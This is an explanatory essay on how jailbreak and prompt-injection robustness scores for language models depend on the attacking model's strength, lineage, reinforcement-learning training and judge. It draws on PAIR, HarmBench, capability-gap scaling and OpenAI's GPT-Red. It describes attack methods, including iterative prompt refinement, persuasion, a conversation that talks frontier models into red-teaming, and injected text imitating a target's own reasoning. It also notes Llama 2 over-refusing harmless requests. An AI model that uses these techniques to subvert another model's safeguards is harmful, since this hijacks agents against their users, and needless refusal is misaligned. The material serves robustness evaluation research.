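# How measured robustness depends on the strength and lineage of the automated attacker

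## What does a robustness score measure, and what part does the attacker play in it?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, to refuse certain requests, such as help with malware, fraud or weapons. A model's robustness is how well it keeps refusing, and keeps serving its user, when someone is trying to make it do otherwise. Researchers mostly measure robustness by attacking the model with a program that tries to make it comply with each of a set of harmful requests, then counting the successes. That program is now often a language model too, because skilled human testers are expensive and a model can make hundreds of thousands of attempts.

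An attack success rate of 5% may mean that the model is hard to break or that the attacker was weak. The rate alone doesn't show which, but papers and safety reports usually present it as a property of the model under test.

The target is the model or system under attack. The attacker is the person, algorithm or language model (an "attacker model") that produces the attacks, and the judge is the model or rule that decides whether an attack succeeded. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user or developer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider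 works against the user.

### One automated test

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced a simple and widely copied procedure called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. For example, the request might be for a phishing email, which the target refuses to write when asked directly. The attacker model receives the request and a description of its task, then writes a prompt, which the target answers. The judge scores the prompt and answer together, giving a one for a jailbreak and a zero for anything else. If the score is zero, the attacker model receives the prompt, answer and score, and uses them to write a new prompt. The attacker model keeps the whole history of the exchange, but the target receives each prompt without that history.

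The loop stops at the first success or when the budget runs out. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, each with at most three rounds, so the target faced no more than 90 queries per request. Most successes came in the first or second round. In conversations longer than 50 rounds, the results got worse because the attacker model started repeating itself.

PAIR is a black-box attack: the attacker can query the target and see its replies but nothing inside it. Nasr and colleagues also distinguish a black-box attacker that sees the probabilities behind each reply. A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute how each piece of the input affects the output. The best-known white-box method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), uses that information to search for a string of text that makes the target comply, and needed around 256,000 queries per request in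 Chao and colleagues' comparison. A no-access attacker gets no feedback from the target, which *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calls the "no-box" setting. Such an attacker must use prompts written in advance, or develop them on another model, the source model, and hope that they transfer.

Nasr and colleagues point out that gradient methods, evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and human testers all follow the same loop of trying an attack, scoring the result and revising the attack. An adaptive attacker designs or adjusts its attack for the particular target, whereas a static attack is a list of prompts fixed beforehand.

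Chao and colleagues also changed only the attacker model while testing the same target, the open chatbot Vicuna-13B, on 100 harmful requests. PAIR broke the target on 88% of the requests when the attacker was Mixtral, another open model, 78% when it was a copy of Vicuna, and 69% when it was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The share of requests the target withstood therefore ranged from 12% to 31%, depending on the attacker. GPT-3.5 had the lowest success rate even though it was the largest of the three attackers. Chao and colleagues suspect that its safety training held it back from writing attacks, and that the open models were easier to fit to the output format PAIR needs.

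### From attempts to a score

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, most studies count goals reached rather than attacks that worked. If the attacker gets the phishing email on the ninetieth try, the case counts as one success. The definition should therefore include the number of tries, as in ASR@k, the rate when the attacker has k attempts per case.

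If each attempt on a case succeeds independently with probability p, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts, the number used in a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues analyzed. In that comparison, one attack method scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and GCG scored 31%, but the first method's score used the best of 392 replies per request, while GCG's used only one reply.

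The success probability p varies between real cases. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every case had carried the same 17.8% risk and the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been practically 100%. So either some cases were much harder than others, or the later attempts largely repeated the earlier ones. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

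### Why a sound test can only flatter the target

Measured robustness is one minus the ASR, and writing it out in full shows what it depends on:

R(target; attacker, budget, judge) = 1 − ASR(target; attacker, budget, judge)

People who deploy a model would rather know its worst-case robustness, which is its robustness against the best attacker the threat model allows. (A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do.) Worst-case robustness is one minus the maximum ASR over all allowed attackers. A test can try only a few of them, and the maximum over a few cannot exceed the maximum over all, so measured robustness is either equal to worst-case robustness or too high. Adding an attacker to the test can only lower measured robustness or leave it unchanged.

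The argument predates language-model jailbreaks and comes from work on image classifiers. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, wrote that a successful attack proves the model can fail in a given case, while a failed attack does not rule out that another would have worked. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) states the practical consequence, also for image classifiers, that a stronger attack gives a lower and tighter upper bound on robustness.

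The bound can be very loose. In Goodfellow's example with two test cases, one attack breaks only the first case and another breaks only the second. A table listing the strongest single attack reports a 50% success rate, although an adversary who tries both attacks breaks both cases. With n attacks that each break a different one of n cases, the strongest single attack has a success rate of 1/n, but an adversary who tries them all still has a success rate of 100%. The solution is to count a case as broken if any attacker breaks it. The result still covers only the attackers that were run and the requests in the test set.

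All of this needs a sound judge, one that never credits an attack that failed. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for an unsound one. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts, then the expected score for single attempts is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chao and colleagues checked their judge, the classifier Llama Guard, against human labels on 100 examples. It missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the rest. With those rates, the formula turns a true ASR of 50% into a measured 30%, and a true ASR of 2% into a measured 8%. Below a true ASR of about 13%, this judge makes a target look less robust than it is, and the upper bound no longer holds. This calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same from target to target, which Chouldechova and colleagues warn against taking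 for granted. Still, well-defended models tend to have ASRs in the low single digits, where a few false alarms can outnumber the real successes.

The choice of judge can reverse which of two models appears more robust. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges identical outputs from two Llama models under the same GCG attack. The judges' attack success rates for Llama-3 ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The judge with the lowest Llama-3 rate put Llama-2 at 4.4%, which made Llama-2 look more vulnerable. Llama-2 looked safer according to the judge with the highest Llama-3 rate, which put it at 3.5%, partly because that judge flagged refusals that mentioned bombs as successful attacks. Human labels showed no real difference between the two models, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%.

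Having several models check each apparent success is a decent precaution against false positives. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco sent every apparent success to five judge models from five companies and kept only those that at least four confirmed. In one campaign, which ran PAIR against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the apparent successes. The panel never saw attacks that the first scorer had marked as failures, so it could not catch any successes the scorer had missed. Missed successes lower the ASR, though, so the upper bound still holds.

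### Strength, lineage and the pair

Attacker strength means how often an attacker succeeds against a fixed set of targets. It depends on factors such as general capability, training for attack, adaptation and budget. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that more capable models attack better, and that success falls steeply once the target is more capable than the attacker. Training can also add to an attacker's strength, since a model rewarded for successful jailbreaks may learn things that its general ability would not supply.

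Finally, the attacker must be willing to attack. An attacker model with its safety training intact may refuse, and its low score then reflects the refusal rather than a lack of skill. Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned their attacker models on close to 1,500 harmful examples until they stopped refusing. Franco used open models that someone had already modified to stop them refusing.

Lineage, unlike strength, concerns what the attacker and the target have in common. They may share base weights, as when developers fine-tune both from one published model. Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks developed on a pretrained model transfer best to models fine-tuned from it. One model may also have been distilled from the other, meaning that it learned to imitate the other's outputs without sharing its weights. Both may have trained on much the same data, or come from one developer that used the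 same safety rules and training methods for both. These ties often occur together, but not always. Panfilov and colleagues made an attacker by removing the refusals from a Llama model, so it shares nearly everything with the original, whereas a copy distilled by a rival company might share only the original's writing style.

A small table with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. The entries are ASRs, with the same requests, budget and judge throughout.

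| Invented figures | Target X | Target Y | Attacker's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Attacker B | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Target's average | 25% | 25% | |

A laboratory that has only attacker A will report that X is much more robust than Y, while one that has only attacker B will report the opposite. Both will have measured correctly. B is stronger on average, but strength alone can't explain this pattern, because an attacker that was simply better than A would do better against both targets. Since X and Y have the same average across the two attackers, the whole difference between them in either row is due to the pairing of attacker and target. Perhaps A shares base weights with Y and B with X, or perhaps A relies on a style of persuasion that Y is vulnerable to. The table doesn't provide enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

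Taking the highest success rate in each column doesn't settle the ranking either. It gives 40% for X and 30% for Y, so Y looks safer. But if B's successes against X include all of A's, while the two attackers break entirely different requests on Y, then counting every request that either attacker breaks gives 40% for X and 50% for Y, which reverses the ranking.

In Franco's study, two attack methods, TAP (a tree-search relative of PAIR) and PAP (a one-shot persuasion method), together broke Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2.7% of attempts and its successor, Fable 5.1, in 8.2%. Between the two rounds, Franco replaced the attacker model with a newer one from the same Qwen series, so the two targets were tested against different attackers. Fable 5.1 may well be less robust than Fable 5, but the change of attacker could also explain the increase.

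Franco acknowledges this but argues that the swap cannot explain everything, because a stronger attacker should raise all the figures roughly alike. Persuasion rose from 0.4% to 7.6%, while tree search rose only from 5.0% to 8.8% and did worse against the newer model on child-safety requests. This is reasonable evidence that the targets differ, but the assumption of a uniform rise is doubtful. A one-shot method gets no feedback, so its success depends on the quality of a single draft, and a better writer may improve it more than other methods. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

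The obvious way to make scores comparable is to hold the attackers constant. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues did this with *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that many later studies build on. They found at least nine incompatible test set-ups in earlier work, and showed that the length of the target's answer, which nobody had standardised, could alone change the ASR by up to 30%. HarmBench therefore fixes 510 harmful behaviours, an answer length of 512 tokens (word fragments), a deterministic way of generating the answer, and the judge. The judge counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even when the result would not work, so that a target is not rated safe because it is incompetent.

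HarmBench also fixes a list of 18 attack methods, which Mazeika and colleagues ran across 33 models and defences. Every attack did poorly against at least one model, and no model defended well against all of the attacks. The methods are the same for every model, but most of the prompts are not. PAIR, for example, writes new ones for each target. Like other robustness scores, a good HarmBench score is an upper bound on robustness, set by the attacks known in early 2024.

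## Do more capable attacker models break more targets?

HarmBench fixes the attack methods, but methods such as PAIR and TAP need a language model to write their prompts, and whoever runs the test has to pick one. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, the largest attacker model did worst, but they tested only three attackers against one target, and the largest still had its safety training. Panfilov and colleagues tested 22 attackers and 29 targets after removing the attackers' refusals. In their data, more capable models were clearly better attackers. It is less clear how far this applies to attackers stronger than theirs.

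### Over 600 pairs of models

The attackers came from five open families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The targets were the original versions of these models, plus closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, including physics and law, where random guessing scores about 0.11. Their weakest attacker scored 0.15 and their strongest, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.62.

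Each pair went through up to four attack methods: PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo. Crescendo starts a harmless conversation with the target and escalates it, going back a step whenever the target refuses. Each method had up to 25 attempts at each of the first 50 HarmBench behaviours, and a pair's ASR was that of its most successful method.

Removing the refusals had side effects. Some of the fine-tuned attackers began answering the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the answer out of the target, so Panfilov and colleagues added 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples to the training. MMLU-Pro scores moved by at most 4 points, but scores on a test of instruction-following fell by as much as 18 points. The largest drops were among the Qwen attackers, including the strongest. The smallest models were hard to fine-tune and often produced incoherent or repetitive text. Attempts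 in the wrong format counted as failures, so the small attackers may have done poorly partly because they had trouble with the template, rather than because they lacked persuasive skill.

Averaged over all targets, ASR rose almost linearly with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score. The paper gives the rank correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. The trend also held on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, although every attacker succeeded more often there than on HarmBench. The ClearHarm test used only PAIR, for which the correlation was weaker, at 0.62 on ClearHarm and 0.67 on HarmBench.

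Panfilov and colleagues then took the highest ASR that any attacker reached against each target. This maximum fell slowly as the target's own score approached 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker, and steeply beyond that point. An attack's success therefore seems to depend on how the attacker compares with the target, not only on how good the attacker is.

### The capability gap as a formula

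To put a number on that comparison, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. It stretches both ends of the scale, so that a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 counts for much more than a rise from 0.20 to 0.30. For each target, they then fit a straight line through the results of all its attackers:

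logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Here k sets how quickly success changes with the capability gap, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when success is plotted as a percentage. The paper's median values are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, so each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6.

A target that scores 0.80 has a logit of 1.39. An attacker that scores 0.40 has a logit of −0.41, so the gap is about −1.79. The formula gives 1.73 × (−1.79) − 0.79 = −3.89, which corresponds to an ASR of about 2%. An attacker that scores 0.898, the figure the paper uses to stand for a human, has a logit of 2.18 and a gap of 0.79, so the formula gives 0.57, or an ASR of about 64%. Laboratories using these two attackers would report measured robustness of 98% and 36% for the same target.

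I would trust the shape of this curve more than its percentages, one might say, and the paper's own appendix gives a reason.

 

The appendix lists a separate fit for 27 targets. Without the four that Panfilov and colleagues treat as outliers, 19 of the remaining 23 have a positive b, and the medians come to k = 1.45 and b = 1.23. Against the same target, those values give very different answers:

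| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | ASR with the paper's stated medians | ASR with the medians of the appendix fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.62 | 9% | 48% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.898 | 64% | 91% |

The appendix fits use two attack methods instead of four, but using fewer methods should, if anything, lower b. Panfilov and colleagues also describe an attacker as highly effective as long as it is at least as capable as its target, which is more consistent with 77% than with 31%. In both columns, a stronger attacker has a much higher ASR against the same target, but the formula is unreliable for any particular number.

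### Safety training can outweigh capability

The four outliers, the three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, all resist attackers far more capable than themselves. The lines fitted to each target predict that the strongest attacker would succeed on about 12% of requests against Llama-2-7B and about 93% against Vicuna-7B. Their MMLU-Pro scores are nearly the same, 0.21 and 0.22, and Vicuna's developers built it from the Llama 2 base weights. The Llama-2-7B line fits its data badly, so the 12% is rough, but capability can hardly explain such a large difference.

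Panfilov and colleagues attribute the robustness of Llama 2 and Llama-3-8B to safety training. The Llama 2 models are known for refusing too much, including some harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Panfilov and colleagues see this as good news for developers, since heavy safety training can keep a model robust against much stronger attackers, although some of Llama 2's robustness made it less useful to ordinary users.

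Safety training may also explain some of the steep fall in ASR among the most capable targets. Nearly all the targets that outscored every attacker were closed commercial models, whose developers may well have put more work into safety than the developers of the open ones. These targets also faced fewer attacks. To save money, Panfilov and colleagues didn't run Crescendo or PAP against closed models, and ran TAP against them only with the most capable attackers. Crescendo and PAP tended to do better than the other methods on robust targets, so running the full set could have raised a closed model's highest ASR but not lowered it.

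The capability scores aren't quite comparable either. Panfilov and colleagues tested the open models without letting them reason step by step, but took the closed models' scores from a public leaderboard or the developers' own documents. Several of the closed models are reasoning models. If reasoning raised their scores, the true gap was smaller than the one in the fit.

The curve for the Qwen2.5 family, fitted without any closed models, came close to the ASRs on the OpenAI and Google reasoning models, which supports the formula. But in the separate fits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini, the gap accounts for only 29% to 47% of the variation in ASR between attackers, compared with around 80% for most of the Qwen models. The formula may therefore be a poor guide to which attacker will do best against a frontier model, even if it predicts the general level of success.

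### Which skills help, and does the judge matter?

Attackers' success rates correlated most strongly with their MMLU-Pro scores in social-science subjects, such as psychology, and less strongly with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that a good attacker relies on persuasion and some insight into how people think. This is plausible for their four methods, which all use role-play, emotional appeals and similar tricks. But a model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others, and a multiple-choice psychology exam doesn't test persuasion.

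Prompt injection may reward different skills from other kinds of attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), several models, including DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM-5.3 and Gemini models, attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon with prompt injections. Their success largely followed their scores on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model finds software vulnerabilities and builds working demonstrations of them. Argon was also a better attacker than the weaker models the researchers compared it with. One of its strengths was making the injected action look like a required step in the user's task. That takes an understanding of how software tasks fit together, and probably not much psychology. With so few attackers, though, skill at finding vulnerabilities is hard to separate from general capability.

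Panfilov and colleagues also tested whether a better judge leads to better prompts, since PAIR's attacker model receives the judge's scores. For each of two attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, they changed only the judge inside the loop. More capable judges agreed more closely with the independent HarmBench judge, but ASR@25 hardly changed. ASR@1, which counted only the prompt the judge had ranked highest, did rise.

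A better judge helped to pick the best of 25 prompts but did not improve the prompts themselves. It therefore helps a lot when someone can try only one prompt, but little when they can try all 25. Both attacker models in this experiment were small, and a stronger one might make better use of detailed feedback. The result also applies only to the judge that guides the attack, not the one that decides the final score.

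### Will human red-teaming stop working?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and developers have long hired people to do it. Panfilov and colleagues use their formula to forecast that these people will find fewer and fewer weaknesses, because human capability stays at 0.898 while targets keep improving and eventually surpass it. With the paper's stated medians, a human's attack success rate drops from 64% against a target that scores 0.80 to under 1% against a target that scores 0.99.

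The direction is plausible, but the size of the drop depends heavily on how the gap is defined. Panfilov and colleagues compared four definitions. The logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's score to the target's fitted the data slightly better than the logit version, explaining 66% of the variation on the logit scale compared with 64%. They chose the logit because they expect it to work better near the top of the scale, where they had few models to test.

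The forecast concerns targets near the top of the scale. On the logit definition, a human at 0.898 is further behind a target at 0.99 than an attacker at 0.40 is behind a target at 0.80. On the alternative definition, the human's disadvantage is only about a seventh of the attacker's, and even a perfect target score would barely increase it. The two definitions fit today's data about equally well, but the first implies that human testers will become nearly useless, while the second implies that they will lose little effectiveness.

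The forecast also extends well beyond the attackers in the study, none of which was human or scored above 0.62. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people learn over time and reuse a trick that worked on one request when they try the next, which their four methods don't do. An exam score doesn't measure that ability, and experienced testers presumably have far more of it than other people with the same score.

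The correlation also doesn't show that general capability makes an attacker better. Larger models tend to have more training data, follow formats more reliably, keep track of longer conversations, and know more psychology and physics. Any of these differences could explain why they attack better. To find out, researchers would have to change one ability while leaving the rest alone, for example by training a model to attack. Panfilov and colleagues note that such training could make a weak model a strong attacker without changing its MMLU-Pro score. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes trained attackers with only a billion parameters that can jailbreak much larger models.

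The forecast matters less for automated testing because the attacker can improve along with the target. If a developer always attacks its newest model with an equally capable one, the capability gap stays near zero. The formula then reduces to logit(ASR) = b, and the result depends on how well the developer has trained the target to resist attacks.

### Stronger attackers

Frontier models usually refuse to help with an attack, and outsiders can't fine-tune the refusals out of a closed model. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, got around this with a conversation, written by an experienced human tester, that persuaded Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help with red-teaming. The same conversation then worked on other models without changes. The persuaded model planned an attack using one of nine human-written strategies, carried it out over several turns, and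 reviewed what had gone wrong before trying again. It could make up to ten attempts with each strategy.

On 200 HarmBench behaviours, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro broke GPT-4o on 93% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 91%, while human testers reached 98%. Smaller models did much worse in a preliminary run on 50 behaviours, where Claude 3.5 Haiku never exceeded 20% and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on nearly all of them. These results agree with Panfilov and colleagues' trend and extend it to attackers that were leading models at the time.

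GPT-4o's results in the same study fit the trend less well. It was willing to attack but wrote surprisingly poor prompts, although it is much more capable than most of the attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' study. Kritz and colleagues suspect their instructions may not have suited it. If they are right, an attacker's score partly measures how well the instructions fit the model, and a fair comparison would need separate instructions for each model.

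The choice of target mattered just as much. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the attacker that broke GPT-4o on 93% of behaviours, broke Llama-3.1-405B on 96.5% but Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only 24%. Kritz and colleagues think Anthropic's safety training is a plausible reason for Claude's lower rate. A large capability advantage also didn't guarantee success when they attacked a small model that other researchers had built from Llama-3-8B with a special defence. Gemini is far more capable than this model but succeeded on only 32.5% of behaviours, compared with 51.7% for humans and 83.3% for the best algorithmic attack.

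Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used a simpler set-up in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. They gave four reasoning models a page of instructions and let each one talk to nine targets for ten turns, with 70 harmful requests. Three judge models rated how harmful the answers were from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%.

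These figures count a request as a success if the attacker breaks any of the nine targets. Several targets resisted most requests, so the average rate for a single attacker-target pair must be much lower. The study's headline figure of 97.14% also pools all the attackers, so it means that at least one of the 36 pairs produced an answer with the top score for 68 of the 70 requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, gave such an answer to only 2.86% of the requests, even with all four attackers combined.

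Qwen3 235B, a large reasoning model, is the exception. It failed mostly because it often told the target which questions it was going to ask or explained its strategy, despite instructions to keep this hidden. At other times it confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. An exam like MMLU-Pro wouldn't reveal either problem.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to an attacker's success. They gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a model without the extra reasoning training, and only 4 of its targets' 900 answers received the top harm score. But those answers come from about ten requests, each put to nine targets for ten turns. By the measure used for the other attackers, DeepSeek-V3 therefore succeeded on between 10% and 40% of its requests, depending on how many different requests the four answers came from. Its targets' average harm score (0.885)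 was also higher than that of the reasoning model Qwen3 235B (0.55). Reasoning may well help, but this comparison can't show that an attacker needs it, and Qwen3's result shows that reasoning alone isn't enough.

*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tests the effect of the capability gap more directly, using attacker models that tried to talk targets out of their safeguards on six topics. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 succeeded 95% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model, and 65% of the time against a copy of itself. Qwen2.5-7B reached 78% against its own copy. As the gap predicts, success was highest when the attacker was far ahead, lower when the two were equal and close to zero when the attacker was far behind. The pattern therefore holds for at least one attacker that had no special training for attack and is well beyond the range that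 Panfilov and colleagues tested.

The target's size seemed to matter less than its generation. Against two models from the newer Qwen3.5 family, one about a hundred times larger than the other, the weak attacker's results were within three percentage points of each other. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was much harder to break than the older 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. That looks more like the result of improved safety training than of capability. The Llama 2 outliers suggest the same explanation, although here the newer model is the more robust one.

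### When the attacker refuses

In Kritz and colleagues' preliminary run, an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse as an attacker than the later version. The logs showed that it kept refusing to attack, sometimes right after agreeing to do so. Without the logs, it would have looked like a weak attacker facing a robust target.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of the requests to write an attack. Such refusals can inflate a target's measured robustness. Suppose, for example, that an attacker has ten attempts per request and would break the target on 20% of its genuine attempts. If the attempts are independent, its attack success rate (ASR) is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If it refuses 85% of the time, its chance of success per attempt drops to 3%, and its ASR to 26%. The target's measured robustness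 rises from 11% to 74%, although the target has not changed.

Refusals by attacker models can hide the link between capability and attack strength, or even reverse it, if the more capable models also have more thorough safety training. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals for this reason, so their trend describes how well models can attack after that change rather than how well the same models would attack as released.

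To solve this, Owiredu-Ashley fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,724 examples of attacks. The new attacker then held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each combination of five harmful requests and three targets. It broke Claude Opus 4.6 on two of the five requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on one each. The attacker itself refused three times, always against Gemini. Perhaps the wording of Gemini's refusals triggered the attacker's remaining safety training. If so, the target's style of refusing would affect how often the attacker refuses.

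Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues explain in a shorter version of *ADVERSA* that a refused round reaches no target but still uses up the budget. They warn that this makes Gemini's result not directly comparable with Claude's. However, only three of about 41 rounds were lost this way. With only one conversation per pair, chance is a much larger problem for the comparison than the refusals.

An attacker can also become less willing to attack during a conversation. In earlier trials with up to 30 rounds, Owiredu-Ashley's attacker gradually dropped its goal after about 15 rounds and adopted the target's friendly tone, and by the end it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. Kritz and colleagues' attackers also lost track of the goal in longer conversations. In Hagendorff and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds once the target had started to comply.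 Counting refusals would miss an attacker that keeps writing but has stopped attacking, so a tester has to read at least some of the conversations before attributing a low ASR to the attacker's ability or to the target's robustness.

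## How much stronger does an attacker become when it is trained to attack?

Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned their attackers to stop refusing, but did not reward them for breaking a target. Reinforcement learning adds that reward. The attacker makes thousands of attempts, and each success makes similar attacks more likely. Small models trained this way now break far more capable targets, which we would not expect from the trend in general capability. Their results vary more on unfamiliar goals and targets.

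### How rewards turn a model into an attacker

Each round of training starts with a scenario. For a jailbreak, this is a harmful request. For a prompt injection, it is an agent partway through a task, a place where an outsider could plant text, and a goal, such as making the agent send out a password. The attacker model writes an attack, and a validity check rejects it if it does something a real outsider could not. The target then runs with the attack in place. A judge or a simple program decides whether the attack reached its goal, and the attacker receives a reward, typically one for success and zero for failure. Finally, an update adjusts the attacker's weights.

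The validity check has to be strict because the attacker learns whatever earns the reward. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found, as Panfilov and colleagues did, that attackers often answered the harmful request themselves. It cancelled part of the reward whenever a prompt showed signs of such an answer, such as code blocks or numbered lists. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the target to translate it.

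Many of these studies use an update rule called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same scenario, and the rule compares each one with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the successful attacks more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing.

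An untrained attacker may never succeed against a robust target, and so have no success to learn from. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this the cold-start problem in *Climbing the Hill*. If each attack succeeds with probability s, a group of K attacks contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K. For groups of 16, this probability is 81% when s is 10%, but less than 2% when s is 0.1%.

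Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write prompt injections. Training it directly against either of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, left its attack success rate at 0%. They next trained it against a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, then against Luna, and finally against Terra. With ten attempts per case, the resulting attacker broke Luna in 93.8% of cases and Terra in 45.0%.

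The training worked only when the steps between successive targets were small enough. When Yin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-4o-mini as the first target, the attacker later reached only 1.4% against Luna. When they skipped Luna, it reached only 1.6% against Terra. Luna's measured robustness was 100% or about 6%, depending on which targets the attacker had trained against, even though the attacker's starting weights, the tasks and the training algorithm were the same throughout.

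### Fixed targets and self-play

In Yin and colleagues' method, the target stays the same during each stage of training. In self-play, also called co-training, the target learns too. It earns rewards for resisting the attack and completing its original task, while the attacker earns rewards for breaking it. As the target learns to resist one attack, the attacker has to find another, so it can face gradually harder targets without anyone having to choose them.

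Self-play works only if the two sides are reasonably well matched. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates if both models start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore first train the attacker against a fixed target.

In Wallace and colleagues' self-play runs, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and dipped when the defender learned to resist it, as expected. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. This suggests the attacker was accumulating skill, because an attacker that adapted only to its latest opponent would have become worse against earlier ones.

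### GPT-Red

OpenAI published the largest training run of this kind, for GPT-Red, in July 2026. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's earlier use of reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent. Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it against a range of the company's models, up to GPT-5.5 itself. The training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. It concentrated on prompt injection, with less practice on jailbreaks and long conversations.

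In each scenario, GPT-Red can change one piece of untrusted material, such as an email or a search result. It can write and run code, and it can test drafts on the target before submitting a final attack. After a test, it sometimes sees everything the target did, often with the probability of each token, so it has more information than a strict black-box attacker.

The attacker's early attacks were crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later in training, it learned to plant text resembling the target's own reasoning, which the target treated as its own and acted on.

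OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people in a copy of a 2025 competition in which human testers tried to hijack AI agents with prompt injections. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. People succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's extra training. It roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did significantly better when it could test drafts on the target first, but still not as well as GPT-Red.

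The ability to try drafts therefore accounts for part of the difference between 13% and 84%. Training also contributed, since GPT-Red had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 for the same number of drafts. GPT-Red also tended to try more drafts. The human figure is harder to interpret. The announcement gives the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeded, whereas Wallace and colleagues describe average success rates, and the two can differ widely if people made several attempts per scenario.

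Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not consider. A competition with scenarios fixed in advance gives people little chance to do so.

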